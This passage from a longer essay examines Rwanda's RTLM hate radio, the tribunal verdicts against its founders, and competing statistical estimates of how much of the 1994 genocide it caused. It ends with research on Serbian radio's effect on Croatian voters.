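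Li's interviews cast some doubt on the common view that RTLM succeeded because of its lively style. When he asked open questions about why the station was popular, almost nobody mentioned the jokes or the presenters' skill. People agreed that it had been lively, but only after he raised the subject. The exceptions were educated Rwandans, mostly Tutsi, who always gave the style as the main reason. Li suspects that earlier writers relied too much on people like them. Other listeners may have tuned in simply to get fresh news about the war.

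The station also made some effort to appear fair, and retracted some of its accusations. In October 1993 it interviewed a Tutsi minister, who thanked it for the opportunity, and in January 1994 it interviewed Tito Rutaremara, a senior RPF official. Habimana introduced Rutaremara with a long monologue that mocked him as a tall Tutsi in a hotel full of milk drinkers. Rwandans associate milk with Tutsi herders. Des Forges knew of very few occasions when the station let opponents speak.

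Many listeners told Li that they had compared the stations, argued about them and doubted what they heard, including RTLM's broadcasts. After April, some listened because it was dangerous not to. Habimana once asked men at a roadblock to name RTLM's presenters, adding that anyone who could not do so evidently disliked the station. One Tutsi man was so frightened that he bought a recording of Simon Bikindi, whose anti-Tutsi songs RTLM often played, to prove his loyalty.

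A survivor described groups of up to 100 people who listened to the radio together outdoors and then planned the next day's killing. Listening in groups made it more likely that the broadcasts helped people coordinate.

### From grievance to names

The early broadcasts often dealt with history. In December 1993 Barayagwiza recalled on air that his father had done forced labour and that Tutsi children had refused to eat with Hutu. The trial judges considered this a fair account of real discrimination and a legitimate use of free speech. Other presenters used the same history to warn listeners that the RPF meant to restore the monarchy and take back everything that Hutu had won in 1959. Li argues that this was new, because earlier governments had described past oppression to show how much had improved, whereas RTLM presented it as about to return.

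RTLM then equated the RPF rebels with all Tutsi. In November 1993 Nahimana said on air that the RPF was the same as the *Inyenzi*, or "cockroaches", a name for the Tutsi guerrillas who had raided Rwanda in the 1960s. By February 1994 Habimana was saying outright that Tutsi and the RPF were the same. Presenters also claimed that Tutsi owned most of the country's wealth, although Des Forges testified that the great majority were as poor as their Hutu neighbours.

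If every Tutsi was a rebel, attacking a Tutsi neighbour could pass for self-defence. In March 1994 the presenter Valérie Bemeriki reported that listeners had called to say they would take up spears and bows to support the army. Presenters dwelt on atrocities they attributed to the RPF, and once the genocide began they called killing "work" and machetes "tools". The words recalled *umuganda*, the unpaid communal labour that the state had long demanded of almost everyone, so a man on roadblock duty could think of himself as doing his share.

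Presenters were naming supposed rebel accomplices before April. In mid-March Gaspard Gahigi, the editor-in-chief, read out a private letter to show that the RPF had a secret cell in a district of Kigali, the capital. In it the writer greeted several relatives by name. A tribunal investigator later learned that the whole family had died in the genocide. On another occasion a security guard came to the station in alarm because a presenter had described his blue cap, which resembled those of the UN peacekeepers. Habimana assured him on air that nobody would stone him, and suggested that his employer change the caps.

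After 6 April, presenters called explicitly for the extermination of the Tutsi. They gave the names and hiding places of people to kill. According to the judges, the presenters also encouraged Tutsi to come out of hiding and go home or to the roadblocks, where killers were waiting. It is hard to say how often such information was decisive, since the killers already wanted some of the people RTLM named. Charles Shamukiga, a Tutsi businessman whom the station had often attacked, died on 7 April when the Presidential Guard broke down his door. He was a friend of the president, so the guards probably did not need RTLM to find him.

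A few broadcasts asked people not to kill indiscriminately. Most of these showed concern about foreign opinion, and presenters advised listeners not to leave bodies on roads where Western journalists might see them. In June, just before French troops arrived, Bemeriki asked Hutu to welcome them with flowers. Her audience was so used to coded language by then that she had to explain she meant it literally and nobody should throw stones.

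### What survives on tape

Nobody has a complete record of RTLM. Kellow and Steeves report that neither the BBC's monitoring service nor its American counterpart followed the station during the genocide. Reporters Sans Frontières, a press freedom group, worked from 74 tapes, which covered RTLM from October 1993 to July 1994 and included some of Radio Rwanda's output from April. The human rights organisation African Rights obtained other recordings from Rwandans who had taped broadcasts at home, but most of the excerpts it published are undated.

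The tribunal had several hundred tapes, and its judges reasonably concentrated on the broadcasts that the two sides considered most incriminating or most favourable to the defence. The excerpts in the judgment therefore don't show how much of an ordinary day's programming was incitement and how much was music, news or chat. They may also make the station sound more uniformly murderous than it was, especially before April. There is less doubt about the period after 6 April, because many witnesses described the same constant calls to kill that are on the tapes.

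### The Media Trial

In December 2003 the tribunal convicted Nahimana, Barayagwiza and Hassan Ngeze, the editor of *Kangura*, of genocide, conspiracy, incitement and crimes against humanity. The summary that the judges read out in court, ICTR's *Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al* (2003), treats RTLM's output as one continuous campaign that began in July 1993 and grew steadily worse.

In ICTR's *Nahimana et al. v. The Prosecutor* (2007), the appeal judges upheld the finding that RTLM's broadcasts after 6 April 1994 had incited genocide and contributed significantly to the killing. But they found that the prosecution had not proved that the earlier broadcasts contributed significantly to the murders. They decided that the broadcasts from 1994 before 6 April had stirred up ethnic hatred but were not direct calls for genocide. The broadcasts from 1993 fell outside the tribunal's jurisdiction, which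 covered only crimes committed in 1994. The trial judges had got round this limit by treating incitement as a crime that continues until the killing it calls for is complete, but the appeal judges ruled that the crime ends as soon as the words are broadcast.

This division helped both of RTLM's founders, since their role in running the station was clearest before April. The appeal judges found no evidence that Nahimana had taken an active part in the later broadcasts, so they overturned his conviction for genocide. They still held him responsible as a superior, because he could have prevented or punished the incitement after 6 April and did not. They were not satisfied that Barayagwiza had kept control of the staff after that date, so they overturned all his convictions over RTLM. They also overturned the conspiracy convictions, because the evidence was consistent with a common plan but did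 not rule out other explanations.

| Defendant | Sentence in 2003 | Sentence in 2007 | Convictions over media after the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahimana | Life | 30 years | Incitement and persecution, as a superior who failed to stop RTLM's staff |
| Barayagwiza | 35 years | 32 years | None (he remained guilty of genocide over killings by his party's militia) |
| Ngeze | Life | 35 years | Incitement, for articles in *Kangura* in 1994 |

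Rwanda's representative at the tribunal, Aloys Mutabingwa, was angry that the judges had used 6 April as a dividing line. He told reporters that the genocide did not begin that day, because its organisers had planned it long before (Hirondelle News Agency, *UN Court Slashes Sentences on Media Bosses*, 2007). He may be right about the planning, but the judges were answering a narrower question, and the existence of a plan does not prove that a particular broadcast in February helped to cause a murder in May.

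Incitement to genocide does not require such proof. It is an *inchoate* offence, which means that a person who directly and publicly calls for genocide is guilty even if nobody acts on the call, much as a person can be guilty of attempted murder although the victim survives. The words must call for genocide, not just express hatred, but they may do so in code that the audience understands.

The incitement verdicts therefore don't establish how many deaths RTLM caused. The judges did find that its later broadcasts contributed "significantly" to the killing, but they relied on witnesses and particular incidents and did not estimate the size of that contribution. Researchers who have tried to estimate it disagree widely.

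### The financier

Kabuga, the chairman, was not tried with the others. The tribunal indicted him in 1997, but he remained a fugitive until French police arrested him near Paris in May 2020. Prosecutors accused him of running RTLM with others to spread hatred, and of raising money for the militias' weapons. His lawyers replied that he was mainly a businessman and had little to do with the station's operations, according to CGTN (2026).

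His trial opened in The Hague in September 2022, before the court that had taken over the tribunal's unfinished cases. The judges had heard 24 witnesses by March 2023, when they stopped because of his health. In June they found him unfit to stand trial because of dementia. They proposed to continue hearing evidence without the possibility of a conviction, but the appeal judges ruled that the court had no power to do this and ordered an indefinite halt.

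Kabuga then stayed in detention for almost three years because no country where he was willing to live would take him. Rwanda offered, but he did not want to go, and the judges later decided he was too ill to fly there. He died in the prison hospital on 16 May 2026, aged 91. Four days later the court closed the case without a verdict, as it announced in IRMCT's *Termination of Proceedings in the Case Against Félicien Kabuga* (2026). No court will now rule on how much responsibility he bore for what RTLM broadcast. His lawyer complained that his detention had long since stopped serving any judicial purpose. IRMCT's *Order Placing on the Record the Report on the Inquiry* (2026), which the court published in July after an inquiry into his death, records that a forensic physician attributed it to natural causes.

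### Where someone could have refused

RTLM depended on staff and managers who could have objected. At Radio Rwanda, the state broadcaster, supporters of the MRND and of the opposition fought for control in the first weeks of the genocide, and this largely paralysed the station. RTLM had no such struggle, since its founders had chosen an editor they trusted and he had recruited former colleagues.

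Not all of those colleagues were lifelong fanatics. Professionals from both ethnic groups told Li that Hitimana had been a kind man with no particular hatred for anyone before the political struggles of the early 1990s. Radio Rwanda had reportedly dismissed him for insulting the president on air while drunk, so he did not simply obey the government. Yet a few days before the genocide, he used his old habit of greeting people by name to threaten an opposition journalist, Joseph Mudatsikira, who was murdered soon afterwards.

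The managers also had chances to stop such broadcasts. The information ministry complained to them in writing in October 1993 and summoned them to meetings in November 1993 and February 1994. Nahimana and Barayagwiza attended both, admitted that their journalists had made mistakes and promised to correct them. RTLM's presenters then ridiculed the minister on air. Nahimana testified that in February or March 1994 the steering committee objected to a broadcast that accused a traveller of carrying rebels in his car. Kabuga called in the presenters and their editor, and the traveller got a right of reply. Nahimana cited this as evidence that the committee behaved responsibly, but it is also evidence that the committee could make the presenters back down when it wanted to.

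Nahimana intervened successfully once more, in late June or early July 1994, when most of the victims were already dead. He had RTLM stop its attacks on Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general in command of the UN peacekeepers. During his appeal in 2007, he said that he had never been one of the station's leaders and expressed sadness at the messages of hate it had broadcast in spring 1994, according to Justice Info's *Court of Appeals to Render Decision on Media Affair Wednesday* (2007). In April 1994, during the killing, he had told Radio Rwanda that he was happy RTLM had helped awaken the Hutu majority.

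## How much of the killing RTLM caused

The tribunal never estimated how much of the killing RTLM caused, but others have made bold claims about it. Dallaire, the UN commander, wrote that radio in Rwanda was "akin to the voice of God" and that many Rwandans would respond if it called for violence. Samantha Power, a journalist and later the American ambassador to the UN, wrote that killers often carried a machete in one hand and a transistor radio in the other. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, which condenses an article he published in 2007, the political scientist Scott Straus quotes them both and complains that hardly anyone had tested such claims. Researchers have argued about the size of the effect since that article appeared.

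### What the perpetrators said

People killed Tutsi in almost every part of Rwanda, so Straus first asked whether RTLM could be heard that widely. A radio technician had told the tribunal that the station had a 100-watt transmitter in Kigali and a weaker one on Mount Muhe in the west. On that evidence, much of the country could not have heard RTLM. But the technician seems to have been wrong about Mount Muhe. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, uses government data that list that transmitter at 1,000 watts. Even so, he calculates that the average village had reception over less than a fifth of its area, because Rwanda's hills block much of the signal.

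Straus then looked at when the killing began. He had starting dates for about two-thirds of Rwanda's 145 communes, districts of roughly ten villages each. In some communes the killing began as soon as the president died. In others it took two weeks or more, and in one, Giti, it never began. Straus did not know RTLM's exact range, so he tried four guesses, and none of them matched the dates well. If the whole country had heard the station, for example, the killing should have started everywhere at once.

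The killing started earliest in the high prefectures of the north-west. He counts this as evidence against the radio's influence, because he had guessed that mountains would block the signal and that low, flat areas would start first. But those prefectures were close to RTLM's strongest transmitter, on Mount Muhe. They were also the political base of the Hutu hardliners, who might have started early there without any broadcasts, so the dates alone cannot show whether radio caused the early start.

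The tribunal had transcripts of 34 broadcasts, totalling about 34 hours. Straus counted how often presenters used words such as "exterminate" and "cockroach" or told listeners to fight, to defend themselves or to be vigilant. The language was worst after early May, when most of the victims were already dead. But only four transcripts come from the first month of the genocide, and eleven have no date, so the record could easily be missing some broadcasts inciting murder in April. Straus also notes that the trial judgment lists only about ten cases in which an attack followed a broadcast naming a person or a place. Even 200 such cases would be few compared with at least 500,000 deaths, although a single attack on a hiding place could kill many people.

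His best evidence is a 2002 survey in which he interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons. He asked whether the radio had led them to take part in the attacks, and about 85% of the 176 who answered said no. When he asked for their most important reason, nobody mentioned the radio, and they spoke instead of fear of the rebels, pressure from other Hutu, orders, revenge, loot and land. Most had joined because someone recruited them face to face, usually an official, a prominent local man or a group of violent young men. These groups went from house to house and through markets and bars, collecting men for manhunts and roadblocks.

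These answers are hard to dismiss as excuses, because blaming the radio would have been a better excuse. But the question misses indirect effects. Suppose one man attacks because of something he heard on RTLM, and he talks nine neighbours into coming with him. If a researcher later interviews all ten, nine will truthfully say that the radio did not lead them to attack, although none of them would have gone without it. So even if a large majority of attackers answer no, the share of the killing that RTLM caused could be small or large.

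Some other answers suggest this did happen. Several men who denied the radio had influenced them said its broadcasts were meant for the authorities. The men who said it had incited them were more likely to have led others and had committed more violence. Straus warns that the most violent men may simply have been the keenest listeners.

He concludes that RTLM's effects were "marginal and conditional". The station provoked some attacks, mostly in and around Kigali, helped hardliners coordinate, and showed everyone else who was in charge. He attributes the genocide mainly to the renewed civil war, a state that could mobilise people in every locality, and a long history of sorting Rwandans by ethnicity.

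### Ten per cent

Yanagizawa-Drott applied the signal-strength design to 1,065 of Rwanda's 1,513 villages. He used software to predict RTLM's signal for every 90-metre square of land, then calculated the share of each village's area that had reception. He measured participation by prosecutions in the *gacaca*, community courts that Rwanda created to try the hundreds of thousands of people accused of taking part.

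These courts sorted violent crimes into two categories. The first covered crimes by organisers, leaders and members of armed groups, which he calls militia violence. The second covered killings and serious assaults by people outside such groups, which he calls individual violence. Both names are imprecise. The first category also included people accused of rape, and most of the ordinary civilians who killed also did so in groups.

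His main equation is

$$\log(h_{ic}) = \beta r_{ic} + \pi X_{ic} + \gamma_c + \varepsilon_{ic},$$

where $h_{ic}$ is the number of people prosecuted in village $i$ of commune $c$, $r_{ic}$ is the share of the village with reception, and $X_{ic}$ stands for characteristics such as altitude and distance from the transmitter. The constant $\gamma_c$ restricts the comparison to villages in the same commune. This matters because RTLM's founders put their main transmitter in the hardliners' home region, where the killing might have differed anyway.

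Since the equation uses the logarithm of prosecutions, $\beta$ measures a proportional effect. The estimate is about 0.5, so a village with full reception would have about 65% more people prosecuted than one with none ($e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$). Few villages had close to full reception. A more typical difference in reception, one standard deviation (22.5 percentage points), was associated with 12% to 13% more prosecutions.

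To check that RTLM's message was responsible and not radio in general, Yanagizawa-Drott repeated the analysis for Radio Rwanda, which broadcast much less incitement. Radio Rwanda was also the new government's main station after the genocide, so it might have encouraged witnesses to come forward. He found no significant effect. This is reassuring but not decisive, because almost every village could receive Radio Rwanda, which leaves little variation to measure, and the margin of error includes effects almost as large as RTLM's.

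A household survey from 1999 and 2000 gave similar results. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more of their children. This pattern appeared only among families who had lived in the village during the genocide, and mainly for sons, whom the killers targeted more often.

He also found that a village had more militia cases when more people in the villages within 10 kilometres could hear RTLM, even if its own reception was poor. Reception further away made no difference, and individual violence showed no clear spillover. Interviews with killers by the journalist Jean Hatzfeld suggest how this worked. Reinforcements arrived from neighbouring hills, led the larger operations and pressured the local men to keep up. Some of the apparent spillover may also reflect record-keeping, since the *gacaca* courts tried people where they had committed the crime, not where they lived.

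With these estimates he calculated how many people the courts would have prosecuted if nobody had been able to receive RTLM.

| Cases | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia, direct effect | | 5,958 | 7.7% |
| Militia, spillover | | 16,470 | 21.3% |
| Militia, total | 77,269 | 22,428 | 29.0% |
| Individual | 432,557 | 28,317 | 6.5% |
| All | 509,826 | 50,715 | 9.9% |

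The common statement that RTLM caused 10% of the violence comes from this estimate. RTLM's share of militia cases is more than four times its share of individual cases, and almost three-quarters of the militia effect comes from spillover. If he had ignored spillover, he would have attributed about 34,000 cases to the station instead of 51,000.

The 10% estimate is also the middle of a wide range. The table in his paper gives a standard deviation of 21,358 for the total, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 9,000 to 93,000 people, or 2% to 18%. This range accounts only for chance and assumes the model is right.

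A prosecution also does not necessarily mean that someone took part. An article from AAU, an association of research universities, puts the number of civilians who joined killing groups at about 240,000, far fewer than the courts prosecuted. If the courts overcounted to the same extent everywhere, the 10% figure would still hold, but the 51,000 figure would be too high.

The share of deaths is even less certain, because there are no reliable figures for deaths in each village. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that RTLM caused about 50,000 Tutsi deaths, but only if deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, which he calls speculative. Militias probably killed more people per man than civilians did. If militias committed half of the killings, the same percentages would imply that RTLM caused about 18% of all deaths.

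RTLM's effect was weaker where more Hutu had been to primary school, possibly because people who could read compared its broadcasts with the independent newspapers. The effect on individual violence was also weaker where the Tutsi population was larger, perhaps because attacking seemed riskier.

All this conflicts with the image of a nation obeying the voice of God, but it doesn't obviously conflict with Straus's view. An effect of 10% could count as marginal, and it seems to have worked largely through recruiters, as his interviews suggest. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) made a related point about an early draft. Straus mainly argued that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence, which no estimate of their average effect could disprove. He restated his conclusion in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?*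 (2019), five years after the 10% estimate appeared.

### Reception and listening

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that the estimate depends on where people could receive RTLM rather than on whether they listened. Researchers in other countries have checked how closely reception matches listening. Adena and colleagues, for example, compared predicted signals in Germany with the number of radio subscribers. Nobody has similar figures for RTLM.

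Studies of Zambia and Kenya suggest that the gap could be large. People there took portable radios to the fields, listened in bars and markets, and gathered around a neighbour's set. Rwandans also listened in groups, and many farmed on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. Danning repeats a story from Li about a militiaman who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio at his ear, then climbed down and told a crowd what he had heard. A reception map might show almost no coverage in his village. The median village had reception on only 10% of its land, and 104 of the 1,065 villages had it on at least half.

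This is a good criticism of the data, but it does not show that 10% is too high. Random errors in measuring who listened usually make an effect look smaller than it is. If people in villages with no reception walked up a hill to hear RTLM, the calculation treated them as unexposed, and any effect on them is missing from the 51,000. The estimate would be too high only if the errors were related to the violence. Danning suggests they might have been, because the terrain could have influenced both the predicted signal and where families chose to live, but he does not show that it did.

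Danning's second argument is statistical. A model can fit the data used to build it and still predict new cases badly, so he built the model on three-quarters of the villages in Yanagizawa-Drott's data and used it to predict violence in the remaining quarter. He repeated this many times with different random divisions, both with and without the radio variable. He scored the predictions by how often they were right about which of two villages had more people prosecuted, so guessing would score 50%.

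| Type of case | With radio | Without radio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64.4% | 64.5% |
| Militia | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Individual | 64.1% | 63.5% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. How well a village could receive RTLM did not help predict how many of its people the courts prosecuted.

That would refute the claim that radio was the main cause of the killing, but it is much weaker evidence against an estimate of 10%. The average village had 389 people prosecuted, and a typical difference in reception changed that number by about 47. Villages varied around the average by about 330, mostly for other reasons, so even a real effect of 47 would hardly help anyone guess which of two villages had more prosecutions. But the main estimates are only just statistically significant, so they should have to pass more tests than a clearer result would.

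Danning also reports that the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm reanalysed the same data in 2017 by commune instead of by village, and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing. Her analysis loses the main advantage of the original design, which compared neighbouring villages within a commune. But if broadcasts strongly increased participation in villages and their neighbours, communes with more coverage might be expected to have higher totals too.

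Danning wrote his article while working for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation. FIRE's plain-language version, *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, uses his results in a wider argument about whether hateful speech turns ordinary people violent. His employer's interest is a reason to check his reasoning, which is easy to do because he published his data. He accepts that RTLM helped men find particular victims when they were already killing.

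### Starting sooner

*How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton, 2024), the newest of the four main studies, used new data on RTLM's coverage to examine the onset of violence and participation in it separately. The argument over the 10% had tended to merge the two. The lead author is the same sociologist who earlier published as Nyseth Brehm. Violence was more likely to begin immediately in places with coverage, but the study found no significant association between coverage and how many people took part, even with what it describes as more accurate measures of both than earlier research had used.

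The suggested explanation is that the broadcasts helped to create a critical mass of people who started the genocide locally. A threshold model, of a kind that the sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced in 1978, shows how radio could do this without increasing the number of killers.

Imagine a village with 100 Hutu men. Ten of them will attack their Tutsi neighbours as soon as they are sure that the authorities approve. Another 20 will join once they have seen at least 10 men attacking, and 30 more once they have seen at least 30. The other 40 will never join. Let $F(n)$ be the number of men who are willing to attack if they saw $n$ men attacking the day before. Then

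$$n_{t+1} = F(n_t),$$

where $n_t$ is the number attacking on day $t$, and the violence stops growing when $F(n) = n$. Once the village knows that the authorities approve, $F(0) = 10$, $F(10) = 30$, $F(30) = 60$ and $F(60) = 60$.

The village gets the news on day 1 if it can receive RTLM; otherwise the men learn it only on day 13, when a lorry full of militiamen arrives.

| Day | Attackers, with radio | Attackers, without radio |
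|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 0 |
| 13 | 60 | 10 |
| 14 | 60 | 30 |
| 15 | 60 | 60 |

With or without radio, 60 men take part, so a court that counted them years later would find no effect of radio on participation. Radio has a pure coordination effect, bringing the killing forward by 12 days.

Those 12 days could still matter a great deal to the victims, who might use them to escape. They could also change the number of killers if something interrupted the killing. For example, if the rebel army reached the village on day 10, there would have been 60 attackers if the village had radio and none if it didn't.

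Small changes in the thresholds can also produce very different results. Suppose there are only nine hardliners and the tenth man is one of those who never join. The nine attack, but the next 20 men will join only if they see ten attackers, so the violence stops at nine. If RTLM persuades the tenth man, the total rises from 9 to 60. The radio is then responsible for 51 of the 60 attackers, although it changed only one man's mind.

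Yanagizawa-Drott found a pattern a little like this in the militia cases, which hardly increased with reception at low levels but rose sharply once most of a village could hear the station. His margins of error are wide, however. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa 2009), an early draft of the study, modelled the broadcasts as a public signal about the value of violence.

Whether radio mainly changed the timing of the killing or the number of deaths therefore depends on how many villages would have reached a critical mass without it. Straus's account suggests that most would have. Moderates in some areas held out for days or weeks, but hardliners eventually won control everywhere the rebels had not already taken. In that case, radio would have changed when the killing happened in many places, but changed the final death toll in only a few.

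The evidence that RTLM affected the onset of violence is now better than the evidence that it affected participation. Nyseth Nzitatira's 2014 dissertation had already linked coverage to an earlier start to the violence, and the new study finds the same with different coverage data. The 10% estimate has less support, since the study designed to improve on its measurements did not reproduce it. But a statistically insignificant result does not prove there was no effect, and an effect of a few per cent would be very hard to detect. It is reasonable to treat 10% as one contested estimate, but not to quote it as the established share of the killing.

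### Lorries and Saturday work

If most killers did not join because of the radio, something else must explain why they did. In *Mobilizing the Masses for Genocide*, Rogall (2015) examined the role of militiamen and soldiers who travelled out from Kigali and other large towns. Comparing villages that received many of these men with villages that received few would be misleading, because commanders might have sent more men where local people were reluctant to kill. Rogall therefore used differences in rainfall. Most villages could be reached only by dirt tracks, which heavy rain made slow or impassable for lorries, especially when the village was far from a main road.

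Rogall compared villages according to how much rain fell on the tracks leading to them during the genocide, after allowing for distance to the main road, rain in the village itself and the tracks' usual rainfall. Where the rain kept armed men away, fewer civilians took part in the killing. Each additional militiaman brought in 7.3 more civilian perpetrators. About 50,000 armed men travelled around the country, so at that rate they brought in 365,000 civilians, most of the roughly 430,000 whom the courts prosecuted. Rogall calculates that stopping these men would have reduced the number of perpetrators by about 83%.

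That last figure extrapolates beyond the data. Rain made some villages a little harder to reach, but the calculation assumes that the same relationship would hold if no armed men had arrived anywhere. It also relies on the same court records as the radio estimate. The basic finding is more convincing, because it fits both what the prisoners said about recruitment and the history of Maraba, a commune that Danning describes using the work of the political scientist Omar McDoom. There was no killing there for nearly two weeks after Habyarimana's death. Then Rwanda's new president visited, the killing started the next day, and within four days most of the local Tutsi were dead. Maraba had poor radio reception, so its history is little evidence of RTLM's effect elsewhere, but it shows that killing on this scale could happen without the station.

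In most villages the armed men apparently did not have to force anyone to take part. Civilians could have overwhelmed them by resisting, but the armed men's presence as figures of authority was enough, according to the American Economic Association's *Mobilizing the masses to murder* (2021). But in villages with many marriages between Hutu and Tutsi, about 9% of those studied, Rogall finds signs that militiamen had to use force. He also finds that militiamen had to be physically present to mobilise civilians, and infers that the organisers could not have replaced them with radio propaganda.

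Broadcasts could still have prompted some men to join militias and recruit others, but the two sets of estimates are hard to reconcile. If RTLM added 22,428 militiamen, as Yanagizawa-Drott estimates, and each brought in 7.3 civilians, the station would have been responsible for about 164,000 additional civilian perpetrators, far more than the 28,317 he estimates. One possible reason is that one of the estimates is too large. Another is that Rogall measured the influence of armed outsiders who arrived by lorry, and a local man who joined a militia after listening to the radio may have had much less authority over his neighbours.

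The state also had a much older way of gathering people, the compulsory communal labour called *umuganda*. It took place on Saturdays, along with political meetings, and heavy rain disrupted it. In *Preparing for genocide*, Bonnier, Poulsen and colleagues (2020) compared places that happened to have more or fewer rainy Saturdays. The study covered the period from the rebel invasion of October 1990 to March 1994, according to a report by NCID, a research centre at the University of Navarra. Places with one standard deviation more rainy Saturdays had 17% less civilian violence during the genocide.

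That is somewhat more than the 10% to 11% rise in individual violence associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in RTLM reception, though the two units are not equivalent. Bonnier and colleagues find evidence that local leaders used the meetings to spread propaganda and to bring people together. Villagers at the meetings could also see which of their neighbours had come. Propaganda may thus have mattered more than studies of RTLM suggest, because much of it came from local officials speaking to people they knew.

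### The proposal to jam the station

During the genocide Dallaire urged other countries to jam RTLM. The idea's main supporter in Washington was Prudence Bushnell, a senior State Department official for Africa who was interviewed for The Nation's *What the West Gets Wrong About the Rwandan Genocide*. A few weeks earlier she had spoken on the radio in neighbouring Burundi, and the next day a woman thanked her because nobody had died that night. Bushnell wanted a military aircraft to block RTLM's frequency, but she now thinks she was naive.

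Her colleagues objected. Lawyers said that jamming was illegal, and opponents argued that it would violate Rwanda's sovereignty and freedom of speech. The Pentagon said that the hills would weaken the jamming signal and that the only suitable aircraft cost $8,500 an hour to fly. Yanagizawa-Drott cites an official estimate of about $4 million for the operation's total cost. A senior defence official finally told Bushnell, "Radios don't kill people. People kill people," and the United States did not jam the station.

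Cost was a poor reason to refuse to jam RTLM. Even if the station caused only 2% of the deaths, the bottom of the range implied by the 10% estimate, that was about 10,000 people. But these studies don't directly show how many lives jamming would have saved, because people in places with reception had already heard nine months of broadcasts, and jamming the station in the middle of the genocide would not have undone their effects.

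The timing of any jamming would have mattered even more if RTLM's main effect was to start the violence sooner. American officials began meeting in early April, when the killing had already started in many places, and most of the victims died that month. A jamming aircraft that arrived in the first few days might have delayed the killing in areas that were still calm. By mid-May it could have done little to delay the start of the killing, though it would have stopped presenters from telling militiamen where to find people in hiding.

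The organisers also had other ways to communicate. The army had its own network, and if RTLM had been jammed, the government might have moved its presenters to Radio Rwanda, which reached far more of the country. Straus told The Nation that jamming might have delayed the violence but would not have changed the outcome. He is probably right about the genocide as a whole, but a delay could have saved people who were trying to reach the border or the rebel lines.

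Jamming RTLM would have saved many more lives if someone had used the time it gained to stop the militias. Dallaire said he could have prevented the genocide with 5,000 to 8,000 well-equipped troops by keeping the armed groups from spreading out of Kigali and the other large towns. Rogall's results support him, although critics doubt that troops could have arrived quickly enough. Jamming appealed to Bushnell partly because her government had already ruled out sending soldiers but might accept a half-measure.

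## Radio across front lines and radio used to stop violence

The studies of Nazi radio and RTLM mostly measured how broadcasts affected the people the station's controllers wanted to mobilise. But radio signals cross borders and front lines, so the other side can listen too. Governments and aid groups have also used radio to persuade fighters to go home. Writers on AI seldom cite these broadcasts as precedents, probably because they aren't associated with a famous atrocity.

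### Serbian radio in Croatian villages

When Croatia left Yugoslavia in 1991, its Serb minority took up arms with help from Serbia. The war lasted until 1995, killed about 20,000 people and drove 250,000 from their homes. Serb forces occupied much of Eastern Slavonia, a rural region on the Serbian border. More than a decade later, Serbia's public broadcaster, RTS, still had an official mission to strengthen Serbian national identity, and its signal reached some villages on the Croatian side. Serbian and Croatian differ about as much as British and American English, so Croats could easily follow the programmes.

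In the working paper *Cross-border media and nationalism* (2011, revised 2013), DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues studied whether Croats listened to this radio and whether it changed how they felt about Serbs. In 2009 and 2010 they took a portable receiver to the centres of 139 villages, where two people judged whether they could hear at least one RTS station clearly enough to listen to it. They could in only 16. For a larger sample of 417 villages within 75 kilometres of the border, the researchers calculated signal strength from the terrain and the transmitters' positions.

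They also stopped 70 people in nine of the villages and asked them about Serbian radio. Where the portable receiver had picked up RTS, 26% said they never listened to Serbian radio, compared with 62% elsewhere. Listeners seem to have tuned in mainly for music, including songs by Yugoslav-era Serbian singers whose work Croatia restricted in public spaces. People who tuned in for the songs then heard the news as well.

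In the 2007 parliamentary election, extreme nationalist parties did 2.6 percentage points better in villages that could receive Serbian radio, after adjusting for the villages' other characteristics. This is a large difference, since their usual share was about 7%. The moderate nationalist party lost votes, and in some versions of the analysis the Social Democrats, who were the most neutral towards Serbia, gained some. Serbian radio may therefore have polarised these villages as well as making some Croats more nationalist.

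A large change in a small party's vote can come from few people. The researchers calculated a *persuasion rate*, roughly the share of people reached by the broadcasts who changed their vote because of them:

$$f = \frac{v_T - v_C}{e_T - e_C}\cdot\frac{t}{1 - v_C} = \frac{0.0226}{0.313}\times\frac{0.562}{0.943} \approx 4.3\%$$

Here $v_T$ and $v_C$ are the extreme nationalist vote shares in villages with and without reception, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares of people who listen, and $t$ is turnout. The calculation uses the 2.3-point effect from an earlier draft, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012). With the later estimate of 2.6 points, the rate would be about 5%. Either way, about 19 out of 20 listeners did not change their vote.

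Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, made no difference to the vote, and villages with good reception of popular Croatian stations did not vote more for the nationalists. This suggests that the result is not simply due to villages with good reception being more nationalist. The result is less secure when the researchers control for the signal each village would get if the land were flat, which leaves only the differences created by hills, the most trustworthy ones. The calculated signal strength still has a significant effect, but the portable-receiver measure does not. The pattern was much the same in 2011 as in 2007, but there was little effect in 2003. The researchers suggest that this was because some transmitters were still under repair and many refugees were still voting from camps.

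They also looked for slogans such as "Kill a Serb" on public buildings, and found hostile graffiti in 36 of the 139 villages. Receiving Serbian radio raised the probability of finding it by 35 to 40 percentage points. One person can paint a slogan, so this is weak evidence about what most villagers thought. The study measured votes and graffiti, but did not measure whether Serbian radio led to physical attacks.

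To test whether the broadcasts' content could provoke Croats, the researchers played recordings to 80 Croatian students in the border city of Vukovar. The 2012 draft describes the experiment most fully. Each student heard about 15 minutes of recordings, made up of three news items and two songs. Everyone heard the same first two news items, taken from Croatian radio. The third item and both songs came from Croatian radio for one group, from B92, a less nationalist private Serbian station, for another, and from RTS for the last. None of the news mentioned the Serbo-Croatian war, but one of the RTS songs was about a Serbian paramilitary commander accused of war crimes in Croatia.

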